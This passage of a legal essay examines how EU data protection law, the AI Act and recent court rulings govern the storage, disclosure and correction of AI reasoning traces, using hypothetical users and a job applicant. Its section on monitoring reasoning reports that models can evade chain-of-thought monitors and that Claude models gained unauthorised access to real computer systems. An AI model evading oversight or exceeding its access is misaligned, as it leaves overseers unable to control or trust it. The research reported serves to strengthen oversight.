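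The CJEU applied storage limitation to a test database in *Digi* (2022). A Hungarian internet and television provider had copied customer data into the database to deal with a server fault, and left it there for well over a year, until an ethical hacker got in. The Court accepted that testing could be compatible with the purpose for which the company had collected the data, but held that the company could not keep the copy after finishing the tests and correcting the errors. A provider that saves traces to fix a fault in its model is in much the same position.

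The table shows what the principle suggests for common purposes. The periods are judgements, since the GDPR doesn't give any.

| Purpose | Need for the raw trace | Defensible period |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing an agent's task | High, though an encrypted copy is enough | Until the task ends |
| Checking a single request for misuse | Moderate | No storage after the check |
| Finding misuse spread over many requests | Moderate, since prompts and answers often show it | A fixed window of days or weeks |
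| Investigating a flagged case | High | Until the investigation closes |
| Studying how a model behaves | High | The length of the study, for a sample with names removed |
| Defending a legal claim | High if the trace affected the decision | Until the deadline for claims passes, or the case ends |

In Germany, a rejected applicant normally has two months to demand compensation for discrimination and a further three months to sue. An employer there could therefore justify keeping relevant records for about half a year to defend itself against such a claim. It couldn't use the same argument to keep the reasoning traces of every scheduling task for ten years.

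When a company deletes reasoning, it has to delete every copy, including summaries, backups and encrypted strings that the current model can no longer use. It may instead anonymise the data and keep it, but free text is difficult to anonymise.

### Logging duties under the AI Act

By contrast, the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, seems to support keeping records. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 places the same duty on organisations that use the systems. Each duty covers only the logs under that provider's or organisation's control, and applies unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

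These duties don't apply yet, so a company can't cite them today as a legal obligation to store traces. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive fields, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as machinery. The amendment is part of the Digital Omnibus package but separate from the GDPR proposals still under negotiation.

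The EU AI Act's logging rules apply only to high-risk systems. An agent that only finds interview dates is unlikely to be high-risk, whereas one that ranks applicants normally would be. Even when the rules apply, they probably don't cover most reasoning text, because Article 12 requires logs of "events" that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its release and supervise its use. A log could meet this requirement by recording when the agent ran, which model version it used, which records it opened and what it recommended.

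There is a reasonable argument for keeping the reasoning. If a ranking agent marks an applicant down because it suspects she is ill, the trace may be the only evidence of that risk. A log without that evidence might not provide the traceability Article 12 requires. But the system's designer could address this by recording that the agent used health information, without storing its reasoning word for word.

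The words "under their control" create another gap. The provider of a high-risk recruitment system is usually the software maker, but the company that runs the underlying model holds the raw trace. The software maker may hold only an encrypted string. If a regulator treated traces as logs, the software maker would have to keep that string for six months without being able to read it, while the model company could delete the readable version after 30 days.

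### The Spanish guide to AI agents

The most detailed regulatory advice on these records is in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026), a 71-page guide from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. The guide is for organisations that use agents to process personal data. The AEPD calls it introductory, and it doesn't cover private household use or the training of language models.

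The Spanish guide often refers to a "chain-of-thoughts", by which it means something broader than a reasoning trace. It defines the term as "the internal process by which the agent breaks down a problem" into successive steps. These steps may include database searches, calls to outside services and transfers between systems, and a programmer may have fixed the whole sequence in advance. An agent can therefore have a chain-of-thoughts without writing any reasoning text, and the advice to document the chain is mainly about documenting where data goes.

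The AEPD distinguishes an agent's working memory, which the agent uses to do its tasks, from the logs an organisation uses to manage the agent. It says logs let an organisation trace actions, repeat a decision and deter abuse. But it warns that they can also become "hyper-surveillance", and that they may be leaked or reused for another purpose, such as adjusting a language model.

Its recommendations seem contradictory at first. For traceability, it recommends logging the information all reasoning processes handle, the sources they access and the services they use, including inputs and outputs. But it also recommends a selective "no log" policy or zero data retention for shared components, strict retention periods, and limits on disclosing explanations of an agent's reasoning.

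The first two are compatible because they apply to different logs. Suppose the employer uses one language model for recruitment, payroll and customer complaints. If the model keeps its own log of every prompt and inference, that log will hold information about people who have no connection to each other. The AEPD would have the shared model record little more than each request's source and type. Any content the employer needs would go into a separate log for each activity, under that activity's own rules.

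In the applicant's case, the recruitment log could show that the agent opened her message and returned three dates. Once the employer no longer needed to explain or defend the process, it would delete this entry. The agent's long-term memory might keep "not available on Thursdays" until the recruitment ended. Nobody would need to store the guess about her illness. The guide also suggests replacing names in logs with codes and giving each category of data its own expiry date.

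The limits on disclosure have a different aim, as the AEPD is concerned that outsiders could piece together confidential information from an agent's explanations. Elsewhere, it suggests giving data subjects information about intermediate events in the chain. An organisation can protect confidential information and inform data subjects if it tells an applicant how the agent used her data but doesn't let any user question the agent about its internal rules.

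The guide does suggest recording the data that passes between steps, so that decisions can be repeated, and with a reasoning model that data can include the trace. But it also recommends "golden tests", in which an organisation runs prepared cases and compares the results with known correct ones. An employer could run these tests with invented applicants and learn a good deal about its agent without storing real people's traces.

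Lawyers at Covington conclude on the firm's blog, Inside Privacy, that keeping lots of data "just in case" or to "optimize performance" can conflict with the GDPR. Both reasons are common in software development, where engineers often save everything because storage is cheap and faults are hard to reproduce.

### The court order to keep deleted chats

A court can also override a company's deletion policy. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. She was handling copyright claims against the company in New York by the *New York Times* and others, who wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

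OpenAI objected, but the district judge upheld the order in June. According to OpenAI, the order affected ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as customers of its developer interface who did not have zero data retention, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI said it stored the preserved data separately and allowed only a small legal and security team to access it.

The order conflicted with European law. Under the GDPR, a company can refuse to delete data it is legally obliged to keep, but only if the obligation comes from EU or member state law. OpenAI had a better argument under a separate exception for data necessary to establish, exercise or defend legal claims, which isn't limited to claims in Europe. But it is hard to see why a copyright case needed Marta's deleted conversation about her rent. On the GDPR, OpenAI said publicly that it was complying with the order because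 it had to follow the law, and was challenging it because the demand didn't match its privacy standards.

The parties later agreed to end the general duty to preserve chats, and the court approved this in October 2025, with effect from 26 September. OpenAI returned to its practice of deleting chats within 30 days. It still had to keep the data it had already preserved, and to keep preserving data from certain accounts the plaintiffs had identified. In a separate dispute, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

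The order referred to "output log data" and did not mention reasoning, but that wording could have covered raw traces if OpenAI's logs included them. A court can therefore suspend a 30-day deletion policy, and only data that a company has never stored is safe from such an order.

### The case for monitoring reasoning

The best-known form of the monitoring argument is in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere. The paper argues that models often can't complete hard tasks without written reasoning, so some of their planning must appear in text that a monitor can read.

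They called this opportunity fragile because further training could make reasoning less readable, and future models might reason in numbers instead of words. They asked developers to measure how well they can monitor a model's reasoning, and to consider the results when deciding how to train and release the model. They recommended using monitoring alongside other safety measures.

Later evidence suggests that monitoring a model's reasoning is useful, but that models can evade it. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) that monitors generally did better with access to the reasoning than with only a model's actions and answers. OpenAI also reported that its Astra models can evade reasoning monitors. That evidence came largely from tests in which the evaluators had told the models to do so, but the company said it took the trend seriously.

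Korbak and colleagues argue for keeping reasoning readable, which doesn't require storing it. A monitor can read a trace as the model writes it, raise an alarm if there is a problem, and otherwise store nothing.

Storage becomes necessary when a problem is discovered only later. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An investigator of such an incident would want to know what the model wrote at the time, and couldn't recover it by asking the model afterwards. Researchers also need examples of ordinary reasoning, because a monitor developed using only examples of misconduct will raise too many false alarms.

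### The case against broad retention

The privacy objection is that almost everyone whose data is in the store has done nothing to justify monitoring. Tomas, for example, is in it because his sister mentioned him. The earlier tests suggest that traces often contain private details that are not in the answers, so a store of traces can reveal more than a store of answers.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the CJEU struck down an EU law that required telecoms companies to keep records of everyone's communications for between six months and two years, partly because it covered people with not even an indirect link to serious crime. The comparison with AI reasoning traces is imperfect, because the state required those records for police investigations, whereas an AI company keeps traces to protect its own service. But the Court's reasoning shows that a serious aim doesn't by itself make it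 necessary to keep everyone's data.

A supporter of retention can reply that nobody knows in advance which conversations will matter. This is a good reason to keep all traces for a short period, but it doesn't justify keeping ordinary traces after that, once the company has looked for patterns and found none.

A provider can more easily justify keeping the reasoning trace, in addition to the prompt and the answer, to detect misconduct by the model than to detect misconduct by the user. Users' requests usually reveal more about their intentions than the trace does. Even a provider with a legitimate interest in detecting misuse should therefore set separate rules for the two purposes.

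### The 2026 dispute over zero data retention

These arguments became a commercial dispute in 2026. Until June, businesses could arrange zero data retention with Anthropic, and its *API and data retention* listed the models' extended reasoning among the features covered.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that campaigns such as state-sponsored espionage may be visible only when a classifier can compare many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

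*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that many regulated businesses found it difficult to use the models on these terms, and that Microsoft restricted internal use of them. Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*), but it considered the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

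On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which also looks for patterns across related requests. The content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer holds. When the automated system finds a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity but doesn't see the text. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share more, for instance to appeal. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review and reporting. OpenAI planned to start introducing the system in September.

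Anthropic announced its own version on 1 September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes three options a business can switch on separately: storage in its own cloud account, encryption keys it manages, and fully automated review. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate them. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention.

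Willing's headline described this as dropping the retention requirement. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reported more precisely that customers must still store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, but can do so in their own cloud accounts, so the data is still kept but a different company holds it.

In early December, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default retention period for the Fable and Mythos models, including version 5.2. Anthropic had begun offering Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases, and eligible businesses could still use the temporary exception for their own internal applications. The exception runs until 31 December for Fable 5 and 5.1 on Amazon's cloud services, according to HKU SPACE's copy of an Amazon announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. Businesses can still get ordinary zero data retention for Anthropic's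 other models.

The table lists the main retention periods from Anthropic's current *API and data retention*, its page on Covered Models, its *How long do you store my organization's data?* and its consumer policy.

| Data held by Anthropic | Period |
|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs from the developer interface, standard terms | Up to 30 days |
| The same for Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days by default |
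| The same under zero data retention | Not stored after the response |
| Business inputs and outputs flagged by safety systems | Up to 2 years, even under zero data retention |
| Safety scores for flagged business chats | Up to 7 years |
| Data attached to business users' feedback | 5 years |
| Business session transcripts from users' machines, where the compliance tool collects them | 6 years, unless the customer sets another period |
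| Consumer chats, after the user deletes them | Up to 30 days |
| Consumer chats, if the user allows training | Up to 5 years, without identifying details |

The two-year period for flagged content is harder to defend than the 30-day window. If an automated system flagged the conversation by mistake, the guess about the applicant's illness could be kept long after the recruitment had ended. Storage limitation would require Anthropic to delete the conversation once a reviewer had cleared it, unless it had another specific reason to keep it. The wording "up to" two years allows earlier deletion but doesn't require it.

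### Do "outputs" include the raw trace?

None of these policies states whether the raw trace counts as an output. Anthropic refers to "outputs", "responses" and "model completions", while OpenAI refers to "model responses". These terms could cover only what the customer receives or everything the model generates.

The broad reading is more likely for Anthropic. Anthropic lists "Thinking" as eligible for zero data retention, which would be a strange assurance if it could store the reasoning anyway. The distinction also matters less because both the responses and an agent's later requests include the encrypted trace. If Anthropic keeps these in full for 30 days, it keeps a trace it can decrypt.

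A business should therefore assume that a provider that keeps outputs also keeps the raw reasoning trace or can recover it. The business should ask for a contract that names reasoning, which is the most sensitive text, because the parties could otherwise dispute whether a promise not to store "responses" covers it.

### Can customer-held storage or keys settle the matter?

Both new systems reduce risks. If the employer stores the monitoring data, someone who breaks into the provider's systems can't steal it from there, and the provider's staff can't browse it. A court order against the provider would also be less likely to reach it, although a court could still make an order against the employer.

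Even when customers hold the keys, the provider's software can still process the text, and monitoring requires this because an automated system has to read a conversation to find anything in it. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, describes some technology that can make this safer. Confidential computing isolates data in protected hardware while a program works on it, and remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties.

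A provider could also remain a controller for its misuse searches even if its employees never see any of the text. In a 2018 case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took while preaching from door to door, the CJEU held that an organisation can be a controller without having access to the data.

Moving the data doesn't shorten the storage period either. The applicant's details are still kept for the length of the monitoring window, now by her prospective employer. If the stored record includes a readable trace, the employer can see a guess about her health that the provider would otherwise have hidden, while a sealed trace again leaves the employer responsible for text it can't check. A good design would keep the trace sealed from the employer's recruiters, release it only for a specific investigation and delete it automatically when the window ends.

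Customer-held data works well against stolen passwords, because the customer is the victim and wants to know, but less well when the customer is misusing the model, because the customer then controls the evidence. OpenAI still receives a signal it can act on, and Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers on all traffic, but neither company can read the full record without the customer's cooperation.

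The same restriction affects research into the models. Researchers can learn very little from a "high severity" signal about why a model misbehaved, and the trace that might explain it stays with the customer. Providers can ask customers to share such cases, but will probably learn more from consumer services, where they already store conversations. Neither new system covers those services. A bank can negotiate over who stores its data, but Marta has to accept the provider's standard terms. Tomas doesn't know that there is anything to negotiate.

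## Can people get a copy of the reasoning about them?

People can probably get the parts of a stored reasoning trace that are about them, exactly as the model wrote them, but often not the whole trace. The CJEU's rulings on access came from disputes about credit files, medical records and a newsletter, and how they apply to reasoning traces is not settled.

Early complaints about access to AI systems concerned the models themselves. *The right of access to large language models* (2024), an article by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, describes one from noyb. ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and OpenAI refused to disclose what its models contained. A stored trace is much easier to search than a model's weights. VISCHER considered logs of an AI system's inputs and outputs to be typically open to access requests, but wrote this six weeks before OpenAI introduced o1.

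### What Article 15 provides

The right of access has three parts, according to the EDPB. Marta can ask the chatbot provider to confirm whether it processes personal data about her, give her information about the processing, and give her a copy of the data. She doesn't have to use a form or explain why she is asking, and the first copy is free.

The information includes the purposes of the processing, the storage period, the recipients, and the source of any data Marta didn't supply herself. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the CJEU held that people can insist on the names of the actual recipients, unless the controller can't identify them or shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Marta could therefore find out which outside firm's reviewers had received her conversation, even if the privacy notice mentioned only "service providers".

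A person has a weaker right to know which of the provider's employees read the reasoning about her. In *Pankki S* (2023), a customer of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his records. The CJEU held that he could learn when and why employees had consulted them, but not normally the employees' names.

### What counts as a copy

The leading case is the CJEU's *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), usually called *CRIF* after the credit information company involved. In December 2018, F.F. asked CRIF for his data, including copies of the emails and database extracts that contained it. CRIF sent him a summary list of the data. The Austrian data protection authority accepted this, and an Austrian court then asked the CJEU what the GDPR means by a "copy".

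The CJEU held that a person must receive a "faithful and intelligible reproduction" of all their data. A general description or a list of categories isn't enough. But the word "copy" refers to the data, not the document that contains it, so people have no automatic right to whole documents. They can get an extract, or even an entire document, if they need it to exercise their GDPR rights effectively.

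The Court considered context essential where a controller has generated data from other data, or where an empty field reveals something about the person. Models draw both kinds of conclusion. The model inferred from the wording of Marta's message that she sounded depressed. If it had also written that she probably lives alone because she never mentions a partner, that conclusion would have come from missing information. Marta can't judge either statement without seeing what the model based it on, so she should get the surrounding passage too.

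A person who asks for the reasoning about them will rarely need the entire trace. It may run to thousands of words, and a long comparison of opening phrases for a letter would not help them understand a guess about depression. *YS* may also exclude passages of pure legal analysis. The case for disclosing the whole trace is stronger when an agent has assessed a person step by step, for example when ranking applicants, because each conclusion may depend on the one before.

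### Is a reasoning summary enough?

A provider that stores the raw trace might prefer to send Marta the reasoning summary, but that would probably not satisfy *CRIF*. The summarising model could reduce "She sounds depressed, so the tone should be gentle" to "Considering a sensitive tone", which is a reasonable summary but leaves out the statement Marta is most likely to dispute.

Article 12 requires the provider's answer to be concise and easy to understand, which a raw trace often isn't. The provider can meet that requirement by quoting every statement about Marta, with enough context to make sense of each one. It can add a summary, but it can't send the summary instead of the quotes.

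If the provider stores a summary as well as the raw trace, the summary is also personal data, and Marta can ask for both. If the provider has kept only the summary, she can get only the summary.

### When the company no longer has the trace

Zetoony (2023), in *Under the GDPR, Do Organizations Need to Search the Prompts They Submitted*, argues that organisations may have to search the AI prompts they have stored, but not those they deleted before an access request arrived. The same should apply to reasoning traces. VISCHER notes that the right of access covers only data that already exists, so the provider doesn't have to run the model again to recreate a trace. A new run would probably produce different text anyway.

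The provider must check for every copy of the trace before it says that it has none. It may have deleted the ordinary log but still hold the trace in a backup, in a file of flagged conversations or in encrypted form.

If the retention period is short, a trace may also be deleted before the provider has to reply. Suppose a provider deletes traces after 30 days and Marta makes her request on day 20. The reply might not be due until about day 50. The EDPB expects the information to be complete at the time of the request, so the provider should set the trace aside when the request arrives, rather than let it be deleted and then report that it holds no trace.

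Zetoony adds that an organisation needn't search prompts if they only repeat personal data it is already giving the person. That argument works less well for traces. The chemotherapy appears in both Marta's prompt and the trace, but the guess about depression appears only in the trace, and the provider can't know this without reading the trace.

### When the company can't identify the person

Under Article 11, a controller that can show it can't identify the requester doesn't have to provide access, unless the requester supplies enough information to be identified. This is unlikely to affect Marta, because she has an account. If the provider has reasonable doubts about who she is, it can ask for proof, but only as much as it needs to confirm her identity.

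Tomas would find it much harder. He would have to know, or guess, that his sister had mentioned him to a chatbot. A search for "Tomas" would find every other Tomas and miss passages that call him "her brother". He could help by giving Marta's name and email address, but then if the provider even confirmed that it holds data about him, it would reveal something about her private conversations. The provider could reasonably refuse to search her account on his word alone.

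The applicant in the recruitment example is in a better position. Her prospective employer knows her name, her email address and roughly when it was arranging her interview, so it can find the conversation.

### When the trace contains other people's data

Under Article 15(4), giving someone a copy must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. The EDPB gives the example of an adult who was in care as a child and asks the youth welfare office for the files. The files may contain sensitive information about parents, social workers or other children. The office may have to redact some of it, such as names.

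In a trace about a family, removing names may not protect anyone. Marta knows who her guarantor is, so she would understand the sentence about debts just as well with "Tomas" blacked out. The provider has to consider what she would learn from each sentence. She told the model that Tomas was the guarantor but not that he had debts, so she may not know about them.

Workplace traces can expose colleagues in the same way. VISCHER predicted that people would soon use access requests to find out what a company's employees had told its internal chatbot about them, and thought the company could restrict access where necessary to protect those employees. If a manager's prompt names the colleague who complained about someone, the model may repeat the name in its reasoning. The company could withhold the colleague's identity and disclose the substance of the complaint, provided that this doesn't reveal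 who made it.

### When the trace reveals trade secrets

The "rights and freedoms of others" include trade secrets and intellectual property. In *CRIF*, the CJEU said that a controller must balance these against the right of access and, where possible, communicate the data in a way that respects both. The controller should not withhold all the information.

A provider can argue that one trace reveals little about how its model works, but thousands could help a competitor train a rival model. However, the right of access belongs to living people and covers only data about them. A competitor would mainly want traces that solve difficult problems in mathematics or programming, and most of that text is not personal data. A statement such as "She sounds depressed" would be of little use to it. The provider could therefore disclose the statements about Marta and leave out the planning between them,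 unless she needs the planning to understand the statements.

The provider has a better reason to redact a passage that quotes confidential instructions, whether its own or a business customer's. It could also let Marta read a disputed passage through a secure viewer, since the GDPR's recitals encourage remote access.

Some of the companies' reasons for hiding traces from users would not justify refusing an access request. A provider may be right not to display raw reasoning that breaks its content policies, but Article 15 has no exception for text that a company finds embarrassing.

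Since the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling in 2025, a controller that claims trade secrecy has had to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the claim against the person's right of access and decides what they can see.

### When the request is abusive

Article 12(5) allows a controller to refuse a manifestly unfounded or excessive request, or to charge a reasonable fee for it. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), known as *Brillen Rottler*, deals with whether a person's first request can be excessive. A man living in Austria subscribed to the newsletter of a family-run optician in Germany and asked for access to his data thirteen days later. The optician refused, citing reports that he regularly signed up for newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. He demanded at least 1,000 euros.

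On 19 March 2026, the CJEU held that even a first request can be excessive, but only if the controller proves an abusive intention. The controller must show that the person was trying to create artificial grounds for compensation, rather than to learn about the processing and check that it was lawful. Relevant circumstances include whether the person had to provide the data, why they did so, how soon afterwards they made the request and how they behaved. A public record of many similar requests followed by claims can count against them. The CJEU left the local court in Arnsberg to decide the dispute.

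According to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, this is a strict test that controllers will find difficult to meet. MediaLaws' *Can the right of access be abused?* argues that the judgment must be read together with the Court's earlier rulings. In one of these, *FT* (2023), a patient wanted dental records to bring a claim against the dentist. The CJEU held that the dentist had to provide a first copy for free, even though the patient's purpose was unrelated to data protection.

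Together, the rulings protect a rejected applicant who asks for a trace because she suspects discrimination, but they would not protect someone who opened accounts with twenty chatbots, typed in details of an invented illness to provoke guesses, and sent each provider a request hoping to be refused.

### Proposed limits on access requests

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus could make the applicant's request easier to refuse. It would let controllers reject or charge for requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A recital would require controllers to prove the abuse only to a reasonable level. Mondaq calls the practical effect speculative, because a controller would still have to show "abuse". EDRi objects that the proposal would let controllers refuse, delay or charge for requests based on claims of abuse.

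The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor welcomed a clarification of what counts as abuse but wanted the test tied to abusive intention, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The member states moved towards that position. Some governments wanted to require only that controllers have "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was abusive. The presidency of the Council of the EU, which chaired the talks, resisted this in its note *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) because it would affect people's rights and did not match the CJEU's latest case law.

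The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from 22 June, would let a controller refuse a request if it can show an abusive intention behind it. One example is a request made to harm court proceedings. An employer might try to describe the applicant's search for evidence this way, although seeking evidence for a case is different from trying to disrupt it. The governments may have changed this wording before they agreed their position in October.

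*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the Commission's proposal to four past workplace cases. In one, six Uber drivers had used access requests to find out how the platform's systems affected their work. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required Uber to disclose certain personal data and meaningful information about some automated decisions. According to the study, such drivers could find it harder to get the same result under the proposal, because a company could object that they were only gathering evidence for an employment dispute.

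That is a real risk with the Commission's wording, especially for people who can't afford a lawyer to contest a refusal. The risk is smaller under the governments' June draft. For now, *Brillen Rottler* and the current Article 12(5) apply.

### Who must search and decrypt

An access request goes to the controller, which isn't always the company that can read the trace. The table shows how this applies to the applicant and to chatbot users such as Marta.

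| Where the trace is | Who must answer | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot provider's servers | The provider | A search of the user's account |
| The employer's database, as an encrypted trace | The employer | Finding the conversation and having the provider decrypt the trace |
| Logs the provider keeps on the employer's behalf | The employer | Instructing the provider to search |
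| The provider's own records of possible misuse | The provider | A search, probably with the employer's help to identify the applicant |
| The employer's own machines, as readable text | The employer | A search of its own files |

The encrypted trace is the difficult case, but the employer probably has to ask the provider to decrypt it. Sending the applicant the encrypted string would provide a faithful copy but not an intelligible one. The employer may be unable to read the string itself, but it chose the system and has a processor that can. Article 15 also has no general exception for disproportionate effort, unlike the duty in Article 14 to inform people without being asked.

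Article 28 requires the provider to help its customer respond to access requests, but only "insofar as this is possible". The provider is technically able to decrypt the reasoning while it still has the key, since it does so whenever the agent continues a task. It might still object that the employer would then see the raw trace, which the provider withholds from all its customers.

The provider could extract the statements about the applicant and send them directly to her on the employer's behalf. This would keep most of the trace confidential and avoid revealing the suspected illness to the employer, whose recruiters would otherwise learn of it only because she had exercised her rights. The employer would remain responsible for the answer, so it would need a way to check the provider's work, such as a confidential review by its data protection officer.

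Under zero data retention, the provider may hold only the key and the employer only the encrypted string, so neither can answer a request alone. If the applicant writes to the provider first, the provider can truthfully say that it has no stored trace about her, but it should forward the request if it knows which customer she means. A business that uses encrypted traces should agree with the provider in advance on a procedure for such requests, including how long the provider will keep old keys.

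### Marta's request from start to finish

Suppose Marta wants to know how the chatbot interpreted her message about the rent. She uses the service privately, so the provider is the controller. The conversation is still in her account, and the provider stores a readable reasoning trace with it.

She writes to the provider from her account and asks for all personal data connected with that conversation, including the model's reasoning, any summary of it and any safety assessment. Naming the reasoning makes it harder for the provider to overlook than if she had asked for "all my data". Because she is logged in, the provider has little reason to ask for a passport.

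The provider may point someone who asks for a copy to its download tool, since the EDPB accepts self-service tools as a way of answering requests. But if the downloaded archive contains no reasoning, the provider must look for it elsewhere.

It should search the conversation, the raw trace, the summary, any "memories" the chatbot has saved about her, its misuse records, and any samples it has selected for human review or training. It should also ask its processors about copies they hold. It then has to go through the trace sentence by sentence:

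| Sentence in the trace | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "Marta's rent will be late this month." | Disclose |
| "She is having chemotherapy." | Disclose |
| "Her brother Tomas is the guarantor." | Disclose, because Marta supplied this herself |
| "She sounds depressed, so the tone should be gentle." | Disclose in full, because the second half shows how the model used the guess |
| "Tomas probably has debts, or she would have asked him for the money." | Redact the guess about Tomas and disclose the rest |
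| "Landlords respond better to a definite payment date." | May omit |
| "'I'm writing to let you know' is friendlier than 'Please be advised'." | May omit |
| "Mentioning the chemotherapy might help, but she may want to keep it private." | Disclose |

The sentence about debts is the hardest to judge. It is partly about Marta, and it may have affected the advice she received. But it is also a guess about her brother's finances, which she might believe and repeat. If the provider removes only the first half, she might still guess it from the rest, "or she would have asked him for the money". The provider could instead tell her that the model had speculated about why she hadn't asked her guarantor for help. That would explain how the passage concerned her without accusing Tomas of anything.

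If Tomas made a successful request of his own, he could see the guess about his debts, but the provider would have to redact the mentions of chemotherapy and suspected depression instead.

Marta may also get less than she asked for from the misuse records. If a classifier gave her conversation a risk score, that score is data about her. The provider could withhold details of how it calculates scores as a trade secret, arguing that they would help people evade its checks. Withholding the score itself would be harder to justify.

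If the provider needs longer than the usual month, it must tell her so within that month. Its reply should include the copy and the information about purposes, recipients and storage. If it refuses any part of the request, it must give its reasons and tell her that she can complain to a supervisory authority or go to court.

Marta can't check whether the redacted passage is really about Tomas, but a supervisory authority can demand the unredacted trace and then order the provider to disclose more. She can complain to the authority where she lives, although the authority in the country of the provider's European headquarters may lead the investigation. She can also sue without waiting for a decision on her complaint.

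A court could award Marta compensation for a wrongful refusal. The CJEU confirmed in *Brillen Rottler* that losing control of one's data, or being left uncertain whether a company has processed it, can in principle count as damage. Marta would still have to prove that she actually suffered it. Either route could take much longer than the provider keeps its traces, so when she complains, she should also ask the provider to preserve the trace under Article 18, which lets people have data kept if they need it for a legal claim.

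## Can people have wrong reasoning corrected or deleted?

Someone who gets a copy of an AI model's reasoning about them may find that it is wrong. They can usually have the stored reasoning deleted once the company no longer needs it. Getting it corrected is harder, because the record can accurately show what the model wrote even when the reasoning was mistaken, and because some companies that hold these records can't edit them.

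### Accuracy and the rights that support it

Article 5 of the GDPR requires controllers to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. Engineers use "accuracy" to mean the share of a system's answers that are correct, which the EDPS (2025), the supervisor for the EU's own institutions, calls "statistical accuracy" in its guidance on AI risks. Under the accuracy principle in data protection law, personal data must not be "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". A model that is right about 99 people in 100 has high statistical accuracy, but the data about the hundredth person is still wrong.

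Four rights are relevant to a wrong trace:

| Right | What the person can ask for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rectification (Article 16) | Correction of inaccurate data, or completion of incomplete data, for instance with an added statement | The data must be inaccurate or incomplete for its purpose |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion | One of six grounds must apply, and none of five exceptions |
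| Restriction (Article 18) | Storage with almost no other use | Often temporary, for instance while the controller checks a disputed fact |
| Objection (Article 21) | An end to processing based on legitimate interests | The controller can continue if it has compelling grounds or needs the data for legal claims |

The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists grounds for erasure, including that the controller no longer needs the data, that it processed the data unlawfully, and that the person has withdrawn consent or successfully objected. None of these requires the person to prove that the data is false. If the model's guess that Tomas is a recovering alcoholic breaches the ban on processing health data, he can have the guess erased even if it is true.

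The exception for scientific research could matter for traces, as could those for legal claims and legal duties to keep data. It applies if deletion would seriously impair the research. A provider studying how its models behave might rely on it, but removing one trace from a sample of thousands would rarely damage a study.

Marta can't use Article 21 to stop the chatbot from processing her message to answer it, because that processing rests on a contract. She can object if the provider relies on legitimate interests to search her trace for misuse or to train on it. The Data Protection Commission's *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026) reminds people of their right to opt out of training.

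### What "inaccurate" means for a thought

The best guide is the CJEU's *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the case about the failed accountancy examination. The Court said that a candidate can't use the right to rectification to "correct" wrong answers after the examination. Accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, and an examination script is meant to record what the candidate knew at the time, including any mistakes.

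But the Court also gave examples of real inaccuracy. The examining body might mix up two candidates' scripts or lose some of the pages, or the written comments might not accurately record what the examiner thought.

Suppose that the job applicant isn't ill, and that she drives her father to hospital every Thursday. The employer's records could contain any of these sentences:

| Sentence | Type of statement | Is it inaccurate? |
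|---|---|---|
| "Her message says she has cancer." | False statement of fact | Yes, because the message doesn't say that |
| "She is probably having treatment for a serious illness." | Guess | It depends on how the employer uses it |
| "Is she ill? No, the appointments are her father's." | False hypothesis that the model rejects | No, if the two sentences stay together |
| "The agent avoided Thursdays because it had guessed that she was ill." | Record of a mistaken thought | No, if that is why the agent avoided them |

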